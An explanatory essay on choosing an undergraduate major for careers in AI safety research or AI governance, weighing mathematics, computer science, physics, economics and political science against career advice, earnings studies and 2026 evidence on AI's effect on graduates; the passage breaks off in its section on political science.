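# Choosing an undergraduate major to prepare for a career in AI safety or AI governance

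## The usual advice to study a quantitative subject, and the evidence for it

AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Few universities offer an undergraduate degree in either, so a student who wants to work in one of these fields has to major in another subject that might prepare them for it. The usual advice is to choose the most fundamental quantitative subject they can do well in. Quantitative subjects build on mathematics or statistics, and the fundamental ones have methods that many other fields use.

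How much the choice of major matters depends partly on the country. British students choose a three- or four-year degree at about 17, while American students take a range of courses and settle on a major some years later, according to *How to choose a degree for Earning to Give and Research*, an early post from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice on careers with social impact. The post cites a figure that 75% of US students change majors. British students have less opportunity to switch. In *Maths vs economics degree*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), a student in the first year of A-levels, the exams British pupils take before university, was already choosing between the two subjects. The student expected to be competent at both and wanted to know which would do more good. An American with the same doubt could study both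 for a year before deciding.

Such a student might aim at roughly three kinds of work. Empirical safety research means running experiments on existing AI models to find dangerous behaviour and reduce it, so much of the daily work is programming and statistics. Theoretical safety research is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make future AI systems safe. People in AI governance write policy, draft standards, advise officials and study how institutions could handle the technology. The usual advice was not designed with these kinds of work in mind, and it would be a little surprising if one subject were best for all three.

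### What 80,000 Hours recommends

Students who raise the question on the forum tend to start from 80,000 Hours' *College advice*, by Benjamin Todd (2017). Todd asks readers to weigh two factors above the rest. One is personal fit, meaning how well the student is likely to do in the subject. A student with good fit gets better grades, works faster, enjoys the work more and is more likely to continue in the area afterwards. Anyone unsure of their fit can test it with an online course or a minor.

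The other factor is flexibility: how many later jobs and graduate programmes the degree leaves open, inside academia and out. Nobody can observe that directly, so Todd reads it off other things. Earnings are one indicator, and applied quantitative subjects lead on earnings, Todd writes, even after adjusting for the intelligence of the people who study them. But high pay can come at the cost of flexibility. Petroleum engineers are among the best-paid graduates, and their fate depends on a single industry that may be declining. This is where fundamental subjects come in. An economist can move into the rest of the social sciences more easily than other social scientists can move into economics, and a person with applied mathematics can go into biology, physics, economics, computer science or psychology. Nursing and education come out worst. Prestige matters too, because employers treat a degree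 in a hard subject as a signal, that is, as evidence of ability apart from anything the student learned. (Philosophy appears here next to mathematics and medicine.)

Relevance to long-term plans counts for less, except for professions such as medicine that require relevant study. The difficulty of learning the subject outside a university also counts for less. Technical skills such as statistics and mathematical modelling are the hardest to learn that way, because they need feedback, discipline and cumulative background.

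All else equal, this yields a ranking: mathematics, economics, computer science, physics, engineering, and then political science, chemistry and biology, with the last three roughly level. Students who want something non-quantitative should develop great writing skills through philosophy, history or English, and those who want something more applied might take business or accounting. Todd also likes combining a quantitative major with a minor that demands good writing, such as mathematics with philosophy, because people who can follow technical material and explain it clearly seem to be in demand almost everywhere. Whatever the ranking, a student who would be mediocre at mathematics but great at political science or philosophy should probably study the subject they'd be great at.

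People can easily leave out that exception and the caveats when they pass the list around. 80,000 Hours calls the advice tentative and adds, "We haven't yet done in-depth research into this area". In an earlier post on picking a degree, 80,000 Hours described most of the content as "just a judgement call", based on coaching, what successful people had said and thinking the issues through.

The advice is also general. The page doesn't cover preparing for AI safety, and 80,000 Hours announced its shift toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) only in 2025, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. This matters most for Todd's decision to put flexibility above relevance. Todd argues that most students have not yet found a standout option, so they should explore and build flexible career capital (skills, credentials,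 contacts and a record of work that would help in many jobs). Todd allows an exception for students who have already identified something clearly best. A student set on AI safety at 18 may think they qualify, and some will be right. But many people change their minds between 18 and 22, and a student can be sure about the field without knowing which of the three kinds of work suits them.

### Why economics comes second

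An economics student challenged economics' place in the ranking during a question session on the forum that Abigail Hoskin led for the 80,000 Hours advising team. The student argued that computer science, physics and engineering all seemed more quantitative than economics and had a reputation for being harder, which should make them stronger signals. The student also asked what value economics had for someone who didn't plan to do a PhD.

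The reply made a fair case for studying economics. According to the reply, economics offers different opportunities from computer science, helps a person understand the incentives behind many of the world's problems, and is often a good background for policy careers, though these may also require a master's degree. A bachelor's degree in economics could lead to research at a think tank, or to a finance job and large donations. But the objection was about the order of subjects by how quantitative and how hard they are, and the reply didn't address either criterion.

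A better defence of economics' second place appears in 80,000 Hours' *Our advice in three minutes*, an older summary, which notes that economics offers an especially large number of academic jobs and opens positions in policy. Those options could justify ranking it above physics, even if physics has more mathematics in it. But the order doesn't seem to have been worked out carefully. The earlier post that was presented as a judgement call listed mathematics, physics, computer science, engineering, economics and pre-medicine as top subjects, with economics near the end. The subjects in the top group have stayed fairly stable over the years, but their order has changed. A general list that ranks economics one place above computer science gives a student who wants to do technical research little reason to prefer economics, especially when the ranking is based on policy jobs and academic posts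 in economics.

### Moving between subjects

The ranking depends on two factual claims. One is that people can move from more quantitative subjects to less quantitative ones more easily than the reverse, so a mathematics major leaves more options open than a history major.

A quantitative major keeps technical graduate programmes open, because they assume years of mathematics and mathematics is cumulative. 80,000 Hours' early post on degree choice gives examples from the UK: physics PhDs at Oxford took applicants from physics, mathematics, chemistry or a related subject, and an economics master's course asked only for a strong quantitative background, while no physics master's would take a person who had done no mathematics since school. 80,000 Hours estimates that someone who chose the "wrong" science for a first degree might lose a year or two and some money. The post also cites a 2012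 employers' survey in which 80% of UK graduate jobs required no specific degree, so the choice of subject hardly limits access to most ordinary jobs.

Better numbers come from the annual census of new US research doctorates by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering. The 2024 round had a population of 58,131. One of the census's tables, *Research doctorate recipients who earned a bachelor's degree related to doctorate*, gives the share of new PhDs in each field whose bachelor's degree was in the same broad field. The share is highest in mathematics and statistics, at 81.0%, followed by physical sciences (78.7%) and engineering (78.6%). It is 60.7% across all fields, 54.9% in social sciences, and only 37.9% in computer and information sciences.

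So outsiders rarely finish a doctorate in mathematics, as the claim predicts. There are two problems with relying on this as evidence. First, the figure is 71.4% for the humanities and 70.0% for psychology, and neither field has a sequence of prerequisites like that of physics. A high share could mean either that outsiders can't get in or that few of them want to. The larger problem is that the table shows where the people in each PhD field came from but not where the mathematics graduates went, and the claim that it is "easier to move out than in" depends on both. If a thousand mathematics majors took doctorates in biology or economics that year, the table would count them among the outsiders in those fields without identifying them as mathematics majors.

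The computing figure is the most relevant one for a prospective AI researcher. More than three in five new computing PhDs had a bachelor's degree in another broad field, so a student who chooses physics or mathematics at 17 and later wants a computing PhD would not be unusual. The figure is not evidence that a literature graduate could easily do the same, because many of these people probably studied engineering or mathematics, though the table gives no breakdown.

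### Do quantitative subjects pay more?

The other claim is that quantitative subjects lead to higher pay even among equally able students. Raw salary tables can't show whether this is true. Physics graduates may out-earn history graduates partly because of their degree, and partly because they were better at exams or keener on money to begin with and would have earned more whatever they studied. Economists call the second part selection bias. To remove it, they need something close to a lottery that pushes similar people into different subjects.

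*Field of Study, Earnings, and Self-Selection* (Kirkebøen, Leuven and Mogstad, working paper 2014, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2016) uses Norway's central admissions system as a natural experiment. Applicants rank up to fifteen courses, each a combination of subject and institution. In order of score, which comes mostly from school grades, each applicant gets the highest-ranked course that still has room. Popular courses therefore have a cutoff that nobody knows in advance. If two applicants both want field A with field B as their fallback, and the cutoff for A is 48, the one with 49 points gets A and the one with 47 gets B. They are otherwise nearly the same, so a later difference in pay is due to the course. The study tracked 50,083 people who applied between 1998 and 2004 and measured their earnings eight years after they applied.

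People who got into science with humanities as their fallback earned almost three times what they would have earned in humanities. For many pairs of fields, the difference in earnings was about as large as the premium for having a degree.

The admissions records include each applicant's fallback, so the comparison can also be made in both directions. The table gives the estimated gain in annual earnings, in thousands of US dollars. The middle column covers people who preferred science, with the other field as their fallback, and the right-hand column covers people who preferred the other field, with science as their fallback.

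| Other field | Gain from getting into science | Gain from getting into the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | +53.7 | +5.0 (not significant) |
| Social science | +69.6 | +55.5 |
| Teaching | +38.6 | +23.5 |
| Health | +29.6 | +28.9 |
| Business | −4.9 (not significant) | +58.0 |
| Engineering | −2.2 (not significant) | +52.4 |

In the social science row, people who got into their preferred field earned far more than they would have in the other, whether they preferred science to social science or the reverse. Applicants seem to have known something about where their strengths lay, and those who ended up in science as a second choice earned only about $27,000 a year on average. Kirkebøen and colleagues describe this as people choosing fields in which they have a comparative advantage. Careers advisers call it personal fit, and it is strong evidence for Todd's exception about mediocre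 mathematicians.

The study is less helpful for the ranking itself. Its "science" category combines mathematics, physics and computer science with biology and chemistry, and its "social science" category puts economics with sociology and anthropology, so it can't separate the subjects at the top of the list. The estimates are also noisy. The $69,600 gain from science over social science has a standard error of about $22,000, so the plausible range is about $26,000 to $113,000. The estimates also describe only people near a cutoff whose degree depended on which side they fell. Crossing the cutoff raised the share who completed their preferred field from about 46% to 62%, so for most applicants it made no difference to whether they completed that field.

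*Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?* (Bleemer and Mehta, 2022) uses a grade cutoff at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to estimate how majoring in economics affects pay. The economics department generally refused the major to students who averaged below 2.8 on a four-point scale in its two introductory courses. Among students who entered from 2008 to 2012, those just above the cutoff were 36 percentage points more likely to declare economics than those just below. Majoring in it raised their early-career pay by $22,000 a year, or 46%. It didn't change how many hours they studied, whether they graduated or whether they went to graduate school. The effect was close to the pay gap between economics and other majors in national data, which suggests that selection bias distorts raw salary tables less than one might fear, at least for this comparison.

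However, most of these students would otherwise have taken psychology, sociology or another social science, so the result supports choosing economics over those subjects but doesn't show how it compares with computer science or physics. Most of the students near the line also took the department's business management track, where about a third of the required courses are in business and finance. That is quite different from the mathematical economics that the ranking seems to refer to. About half of the gain came from the industries the students went on to work in, such as finance and accounting. Bleemer and Mehta say they can't tell whether employers were paying for skills or for the signal.

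Both studies measure pay early in a career, when the advantage of applied degrees is largest. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used US census survey data to track how the premium changes over working life. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than the comparison group of other majors at the start and 33% more by age 50. For business graduates, the premium fell from about 38% to 20%. It grew with age for graduates in the social sciences and in the physical and life sciences. In the physical and life sciences, this was partly because so many graduates go on to graduate school.

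Their explanation is that applied degrees teach skills which go out of date. They write a worker's pay in year *t* as

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1)

where *w* is the going wage in the career, *H* is what the worker learned at university, *a* is how much they learn each year on the job, and *d* is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Put in some illustrative numbers. If a graduate starts with *H* = 10 and learns 1 unit a year, then in a career where nothing changes their pay rises 10% in the second year. In a career where a tenth of the tasks are new each year it falls by 1%, since 11 × 0.9 is 9.9. Real jobs aren't that brutal, but job adverts from 2007 and 2019 show the direction: the share of technical vacancies that asked for machine learning or AI skills rose from 3.9% to 20.4%.

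This is not a natural experiment like the other two, but Deming and Noray found that controlling for scores on a standard aptitude test barely changes the return to computer science or engineering. That is the closest evidence here to a direct test of the "equally able students" claim, and it supports the claim. The advantage declines with age, though at 50 it is still large, at 33%. The decline mildly supports preferring fundamental subjects to applied ones, but their main comparison doesn't show mathematics separately.

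A newer objection is that the job market is placing less value on mathematical skill. In *Is a college degree still worth it?*, Angelo (2026) interviewed Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who co-wrote a 2013 estimate that automation could put nearly half of US jobs at risk. Frey said that social skills have gained value over the past decade, "whereas the value of math skills has been trending downwards." The article also cites a 2025 Stanford study which found that communication will matter more at work, while data analysis and accounting will matter less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of US college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In the forum post *Question about my academic situation*, a student choosing from much the same list of subjects ruled out mathematics because of its "uncertain future due to AI".

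Frey gave no figures, and the remark is about skills, which don't correspond neatly to majors. A mathematics student can learn to run a meeting, for example. The remark is a stronger argument against a degree made up only of problem sets than against mathematics itself, and Todd's suggestion of a writing-heavy minor partly addresses it.

Earnings are an imperfect measure of usefulness in AI safety. A salary reflects what employers will pay, and much of the premium at Santa Cruz came from careers in finance, which a student set on safety work doesn't intend to pursue. None of these economists tracked people who went into safety research or AI policy. The pay data do help a student plan for the possibility of not getting a safety job. One participant in the forum session had applied to more than five AI safety fellowships, some with thirty times as many applicants as places. Hoskin and the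 other advisers conceded that some people who try for technical safety work won't get a job in it. They recommended trying anyway, because a person with machine learning skills can go on to advise policymakers, move into information security, or take a well-paid engineering job and donate. That reasoning only works for a student whose degree other employers want, and wage studies measure that demand.

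## Mathematics, computer science and physics as preparation for technical research

The fullest account of what safety research demands is 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review that three researchers in the field read before publication. It distinguishes empirical from theoretical work. It also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from research contributors, who mainly carry out the research. Its salary figure is for 2020, and its estimate of about 300 people in the field is for 2022. The descriptions of the roles are less dated, although coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) have since changed some of the daily work.

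### What each role demands

Empirical contributors mostly program. They build tests of existing AI models, run them and fix whatever breaks, so they need practical experience of machine learning, the methods by which software learns from data. The review gives two rough hiring tests. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Neither test includes a degree. Both predate capable coding agents, so passing one today is weaker evidence of skill than it was.

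Research leads program less than contributors, but they need a stronger grasp of theory and better "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions are worth the time. The vast majority have a PhD, because a doctorate gives them practice in setting and carrying out their own research agenda. Some are promoted from contributor roles, and the distinction between the two roles has become less clear at some large laboratories. A doctorate takes four to six years, and 80,000 Hours doesn't think everyone should do one.

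Theoretical researchers try to identify the properties a safe AI system would have, then prove theorems about those properties or design algorithms that have them. One well-known problem is how to get a system to report honestly what it believes. The suggested test of fit is whether the student could have entered a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one throughout their degree, and most mathematics majors would fail it. Jobs are also scarce, especially for contributors, and most contributor posts are probably in universities. A person can also move into theory after leading empirical research.

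80,000 Hours calls mathematics "much less important than programming and basic, practical ML" for most technical AI safety research. Deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, relies heavily on calculus and linear algebra, and statistics can help. The 80,000 Hours review still recommends a quantitative degree, such as mathematics, computer science or engineering.

Todd's point about which skills are hardest to learn outside a university explains this apparent inconsistency. People can learn programming from a free course, an internship or a job, so mathematics can be a good use of a degree even if it matters less in the daily work. This argument is limited, though, because the mathematics that most empirical researchers need would fit into perhaps five courses, which a computer science student can also take.

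### The three majors compared

Requirements differ between universities, but typical degrees look roughly like this.

| | Mathematics | Computer science | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | Core, up to proof-based analysis | Core, usually about a year | Core, up to differential equations |
| Linear algebra | Core, with proofs | Usually core, one course | Core, often within a methods course |
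| Probability | Often optional | Usually one course | Part of statistical and quantum mechanics |
| Statistics | Often optional | Little, often in the probability course | Error analysis in laboratory courses |
| Programming | One course or none | Core throughout | Some, for simulation and data |
| Machine learning | Optional | Optional, but widely available | Usually in another department |
| Main gap | Software engineering, experiments | Advanced mathematics, experimental statistics | Software engineering, formal statistics |
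| Filling the gap alone | Manageable, given regular practice | Hard for proofs, easier for statistics | Manageable |
| Best match | Theoretical research | Empirical contributor roles | Empirical research, with extra computing |

None of the three majors normally requires a machine learning course, so students have to seek one out. Mathematics students can also graduate without taking statistics, which is more useful than abstract algebra for judging whether a measured difference between two AI models is real. Physics involves less programming than computer science and fewer proofs than mathematics, but its students spend years checking models against imperfect measurements, which is plausibly good practice for experiments on AI. A research lead could come from any of the three majors, since the doctorate matters more than the major at that stage.

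A pupil who loved mathematics and physics, and programmed a little for fun, asked the Effective Altruism Forum what to study, thinking that work on AI risk required a computing degree. A respondent with two mathematics degrees, who had done research on risks to human survival, said it didn't, and that mathematics, physics or computer science could be a solid choice. The respondent leaned toward mathematics because people generally find it easier to move from abstract to applied work than the reverse. Almost all technical safety research needs mathematics, which a mathematics or physics degree may teach better. Deep learning is easier to get into, and a student could start on it after a year or two of university. The programming in machine learning also differs from traditional programming, so a computer science degree gives less of a head start than it might seem to.

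A doctoral student in statistics who was researching AI safety agreed that moving from mathematics to computer science may be easier than the reverse, but didn't think this favored mathematics, because students who start in computer science don't have to switch fields to work in it. The student wrote that a decent majority of safety work happens in computer science, with statistics second, and would recommend them in that order if impact were the only concern.

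How much this objection matters depends on how settled the student's plans are. A major that makes it easier to change fields is valuable to a student who may have to, but a student already sure of empirical work gains little from a subject they would have to leave. For other students, the doctorate census showed that moving into computing from another field is at least common.

The respondent also addressed the worry that much of a mathematics or physics degree has nothing to do with AI, replying that the same is true of computer science. Few people working on AI risk will use a course on databases, or one on computability theory, the study of which problems no program can solve. This reply is fair and removes most of the objection. The respondent also struggled to name an area of physics that was clearly irrelevant to all AI risk work. That is less persuasive, because almost any subject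 could turn out useful to someone's project, and a student has only three or four years of courses.

### What safety researchers had studied

In 2022 an interviewer asked eleven people in and around AI safety research how they had entered the field. All had studied at least one STEM subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Most had done research as undergraduates, often on topics other than safety. Three had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on it.

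Some of the people counted in these totals took indirect paths. One took a mathematics degree, taught himself machine learning, worked on text understanding at IBM and only later began a doctorate in the subject. Another studied computer science and spent a year and a half at Google building machine learning skills before doing any safety work. A third switched from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning after reading a book about the risks of AI. The interviewer concluded that safety researchers should at least be very comfortable with linear algebra, probability and calculus, know basic programming and have taken a course in machine learning. Theorists need to know much more mathematics, because a seemingly unrelated fact may complete a proof.

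The interviewer warned that the sample wasn't random and left out people who had tried the same paths and failed. A commenter then checked staff pages and LinkedIn profiles and found far fewer doctorates. Only one of eight researchers at Redwood Research, which does empirical work, had ever started a PhD. At two more theoretical organisations, the figures were five of eleven and one half. The samples are tiny, and the commenter thought the figures might be unrepresentatively low, but they fit the claim that empirical contributors can do without a doctorate. The interviews show that both mathematics and computer science graduates had entered the field by 2022, but nobody counted how many graduates of each subject had tried, so we can't tell which group had the better chance.

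### Whether AI has weakened the case for mathematics

All of that advice predates the mathematical results that AI produced in 2026. In May, an AI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems. A student choosing a major now might well ask what is left for human mathematicians to do.

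*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so respondents may have become more pessimistic since. But the survey spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were already worried, and its designers call it an informal temperature check. The question also recorded only the direction of the change, so a respondent whose probability of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who decided to leave.

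Among the reasons respondents gave in free-text answers, several worried about funding, and one noted that an AI subscription costs a professor far less than a postdoc. Others were more troubled by the loss of meaning than by the loss of jobs, and found it hard to go to seminars when their own work might not matter. One wrote that "the main career shift I am considering is moving into AI safety", depending on whether they became worried enough about the risk and thought they could help.

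This is evidence about mathematics as a profession, but the forum student who ruled out the subject because of AI was choosing an undergraduate degree, and few people who take a mathematics degree become mathematicians. A shrinking market for professors would do little direct harm to someone who wanted to use linear algebra, probability and the habit of careful proof in another field.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) accept that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help, but argue that people will still have to decide which questions matter, interpret the answers and teach the subject. They name AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians, and note that mathematics PhDs who left academia have historically found excellent work because of their analytical skills. Both work in MIT's mathematics department, so they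 have a stake in the question, and employment records from before 2026 are an unreliable guide to the job market in 2031. They also say that meaningful long-term predictions are impossible in any profession, including mathematics.

The training argument is also weaker if AI can do the proofs, because the ability to do them by hand might then lose value in safety research as well as in universities. Whether it does depends on which part of the theoretical work is hardest. A researcher has to propose a formal definition of, say, honesty in an AI system, and then judge whether a system could satisfy the definition and still deceive people. A machine that proves theorems quickly makes it easier to check the definition, but proposing one still takes a good deal of judgement, which someone without mathematical training would struggle to exercise. AI may learn to propose definitions too, which would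 threaten the theorist's job along with most of the alternatives.

### Whether computer science is any safer

The student who dropped mathematics, a 21-year-old Swede hoping to start university in autumn 2026, now ranked economics first and computer science second. Computer science is a strange choice for avoiding automation, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The Associated Press story *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (ABC News, 2026) reports that hiring of entry-level developers has cooled as AI agents do more of their work.

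Enrolment in computer and information science at US four-year institutions fell 12.4% in autumn 2026, and graduate enrolment in the subject fell 10.4%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

*Graduating Into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), provides the best evidence on what happens to graduates. It scores each major's exposure to AI by the share of tasks AI could do in the jobs its recent graduates used to take. In a hypothetical major where 60% of graduates entered jobs with a score of 0.8 and 40% entered jobs with a score of 0.3, the major would score 0.6. The paper sorts majors into ten groups by exposure and uses employment records to follow successive graduating classes. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, graduates from the most exposed majors became 5 percentage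 points less likely to find work at first, and their earnings fell 13%, according to the paper's summary. Some took jobs in shops and restaurants that earlier classes would have avoided. The gap narrowed with time after graduation, but it hadn't closed when the data ended.

Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers the study some of the strongest evidence so far that AI is hurting new graduates, but adds that it can't show how much of the damage AI caused. Technology companies had begun cutting back before ChatGPT, and earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening. A mathematics major would also score high on exposure to AI under the study's method if most of its graduates became programmers and analysts.

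Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less cause for concern. Using a US household survey, they found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. The two findings are compatible because an average over all graduates can hide problems in a few majors, and a computing graduate who is waiting tables counts as employed.

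In 2024 data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported by Techstrong.it, recent computer science graduates had 7.0% unemployment, compared with 4.2% for all majors. But only 19.1% were underemployed, meaning in work that doesn't usually need a degree, compared with 39.4% overall, and their median early-career pay was $87,000, compared with $58,000. A separate analysis of graduates up to the class of 2025, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that prospects for computer science graduates have clearly worsened but are still better than those for most other majors.

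For safety research in particular, coding agents may narrow the gap between the three majors. Mathematics and physics graduates chiefly lacked the ability to write software, and AI now supplies a good part of that. According to the Associated Press story, physicists and biologists had always taken computing courses for their research, but faced a steep learning curve until the new tools arrived. Physics Today reports that recent physics graduates already use AI at work for code. Falling enrolment in computing also helps. Students from other departments at Northwestern University once couldn't always get a place in computing classes, and the university is now simplifying its prerequisites so that they can take machine learning.

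People disagree about how much students can rely on AI coding tools. In *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur*, Barak (2026) told Harvard's graduating class to master AI, including coding agents, and use it as much as they could, whether their degree was in English or computer science. A reader who teaches computer science replied that nobody needs Harvard to learn to prompt an agent, and that "actual computer science expertise" would give students a much better shot at a job. For safety work, the reader's argument is stronger than Barak's. An experiment meant to catch dangerous behaviour is worse than useless if the code has a subtle fault and the researcher can't tell, and someone who has never built software is poorly equipped to find it. So mathematics and physics majors still need to learn to program properly, even if they later write little code by hand.

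The Swedish student didn't plan to be a professor, so giving up mathematics because of a forecast about professors' jobs was probably a mistake. Mathematics suited them, unlike the other subjects they had ruled out. Switching to programming also does little to avoid automation, since programming is at least as exposed. There is still a case for the decision, because a student who expects mathematics to feel pointless will probably do worse at it. Anyone who wants mathematics mainly for an academic career in it should also take the survey seriously.

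## Economics, political science and philosophy as preparation for governance

Governance employers are less particular about degree subjects than research teams are. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy*, listed the backgrounds on the team he then managed at OpenAI: political science, law, computer science, economics, philosophy, technology policy, and science and technology studies. He saw a degree as a sign of grit and skill in some area, and in many subjects as a sign of reasonable writing ability, but no credential was enough by itself. He interviewed candidates about things a CV doesn't show, such as how they work with other people, and gave a lot of weight to their written work, which he called "the currency of AI policy".

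The major matters mostly for what a student learns and the work they can show employers. They will need that work because Brundage's impression was that each junior research job drew many applicants, while senior researchers were scarce.

### Advice for students aiming at US policy

The most detailed advice for students is "Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy", one of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Policy Career Guides*. Horizon, a nonprofit that trains technology experts and places them in US policy jobs, updated it in February 2025. An earlier version drew on its writers' years of work in Washington and on anonymous advice from about 20 policy professionals. The guide recommends that students follow their intellectual interests, since policy jobs don't typically require a particular major. It lists public policy, international relations, government, law, economics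 and history as useful qualitative subjects, and economics and statistics as useful quantitative ones. For AI policy, it adds technology policy, computer science and machine learning. Philosophy isn't on the list, which the guide describes as incomplete.

They also advised students to consider what they would get from each class, such as a policy memo to show employers, practice in public speaking, or a basic understanding of how government works. Science students should add some policy courses, such as introductory international relations, and social science students should add technical ones, such as computer science. Some universities combine both in one degree. Stanford's public policy major, for example, has concentrations in computational policy and in science and technology policy, according to Stanford University's *Fellowship program positions students to lead at intersection of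 public policy*.

Grades matter most at the start of a career, when applicants have little else to show. The advice was to stay above 3.5 on the American four-point scale, or to aim above 3.8 for a top law school. Many top policy schools reported averages of about 3.6 to 3.7 and admitted plenty of people below 3.5, though many of those applicants had several years of work experience. A student who would average 3.8 in political science and 3.2 in physics therefore has a practical reason to choose political science, even if physics is the stronger signal. Once a student's grades are above the threshold, dozens of extra hours are probably better spent on an internship than on one class.

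The internship should ideally be in Washington, in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank (an organisation that researches policy and tries to influence it). Many policy jobs go to people someone in the office already knows, and it is hard to make those contacts from elsewhere. Some universities run a "Semester in DC", which lets students intern during term, when there is less competition. Most of these programmes seem to welcome every major, according to *Consider Semester in DC programs if you're a US student*.

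The writers also warned that employers may read some majors as partisan. For example, people in Washington associate a degree in race, ethnic and gender studies with the left, which may help with jobs on one side of politics and hurt on the other. They grouped it with campaign donations and public party registration, and expected such signals to weaken over time.

### Policy or a technical subject

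80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* puts more emphasis on knowing the technology. It argues that most government jobs in AI policy call for some mix of subject knowledge, institutional knowledge and skill at building relationships. Subject knowledge means understanding roughly how AI systems work, what the current policy proposals are and what people disagree about. Institutional knowledge means knowing which agency does what, how a bill passes and what is politically possible. Relationships matter because politicians can't become experts on every issue, so they depend on people they trust.

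80,000 Hours adds that experience in industry, technical research or another AI-related field is "often more valuable than a generic policy background". This compares kinds of work experience, so it is not advice to major in computer science over political science. A technical degree is one of the credentials that can establish AI expertise, along with jobs at AI companies, research, courses and fellowships. A political science graduate could establish expertise through one of the others.

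Horizon and 80,000 Hours both recommend fellowships and a lot of networking, and neither demands a particular major or expects a policy adviser to be a leading machine learning researcher. They differ on how much technical knowledge is worth. The earlier version of Horizon's advice treated coding and data analysis as unnecessary for most policy work, though an advantage for some jobs, while 80,000 Hours treats visible AI expertise as one of the main things to acquire. This is partly because Horizon's advice covered all of US policy and 80,000 Hours was writing about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs.

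One reader of the earlier guide regretted double majoring in international studies and public policy, which had seemed at 18 like a good way to show enthusiasm. The reader later decided that hiring processes were poor at detecting real interest, that some jobs excluded people without a science background, and that economics or computer science would have been a better second major. This is one person's quickly written account, but the point about diminishing returns is a good one, because the reader probably learned less from a second policy major than they would have from statistics.

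Policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs are often required or strongly preferred for senior government posts, according to 80,000 Hours. Horizon's earlier version recommended a policy master's by default, after one to three years of work, and generally advised against a PhD for a policy career. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* says a full-time master's usually takes two academic years, with a summer internship between them. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027, works for two years and then takes a master's will finish in 2035. If the main decisions about AI are made before then, the student may have only a bachelor's degree at the time. The 2026 80,000 Hours article recommends avoiding long prerequisites such as PhDs for this reason.

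That is a reason to get some of both kinds of knowledge as an undergraduate, but it doesn't settle which should be the major. A student can learn how Congress works from an internship more easily than they can learn statistics from one, which favours the technical major. But most policy jobs need only the basics of machine learning, which a student can learn in a few courses. The full technical degree is most useful to someone who wants the more technical governance jobs or might move into research.

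### Economics

Economics appeared on both of Horizon's lists because it combines the study of institutions and incentives with training in data. That training is useful at some think tanks, and Horizon's earlier version singled out Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which relies heavily on data and often wants staff who have technical skills or can at least follow technical work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, CSET began researching export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and its researchers later testified to Congress on how useful such controls might be.

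Measuring the effect of export controls, for example, is a problem that suits an economist. Suppose shipments of restricted chips fall 50% after a ban, while shipments of similar unrestricted chips fall 10%. Subtracting one from the other suggests that the ban reduced shipments by 40 percentage points. But if some buyers switched to the unrestricted chips, shipments of those would have fallen by more than 10% without the ban, and the 40-point estimate is too high. Economics students learn to look for this kind of mistake, which someone who knew only how the chips worked might miss.

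How well an economics degree prepares a student depends on the courses they take. Economics PhD programmes look for high grades in hard mathematics, especially real analysis, the proof-based study of calculus. Economics majors can often graduate without taking it. Students who might want a doctorate should check the requirements early, since real analysis usually has prerequisites. The business-heavy economics major that raised pay at Santa Cruz would be poor preparation for a doctorate or work at a data-driven think tank.

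80,000 Hours says that many governance jobs don't require much quantitative ability, although it "goes a long way" in some projects. Research experience matters more, and 80,000 Hours calls it the most important qualification for research jobs. An economics student who has only sat exams lacks this experience, however good their grades. Economics students also need a course on machine learning, because an ordinary economics syllabus doesn't cover how developers train a model or test it for dangerous abilities.

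### Political science, international relations and law

Of the three majors, political science teaches most directly how institutions work. A proposal to make AI companies test their models has to go through a committee with authority over the subject, win votes, and then become rules that an agency can enforce. In 80,000 Hours' view, implementing ideas is often harder than thinking of them. A student who knows how rules are made will see problems in a proposal that a programmer might not, such as an agency with no legal power to demand the test results.

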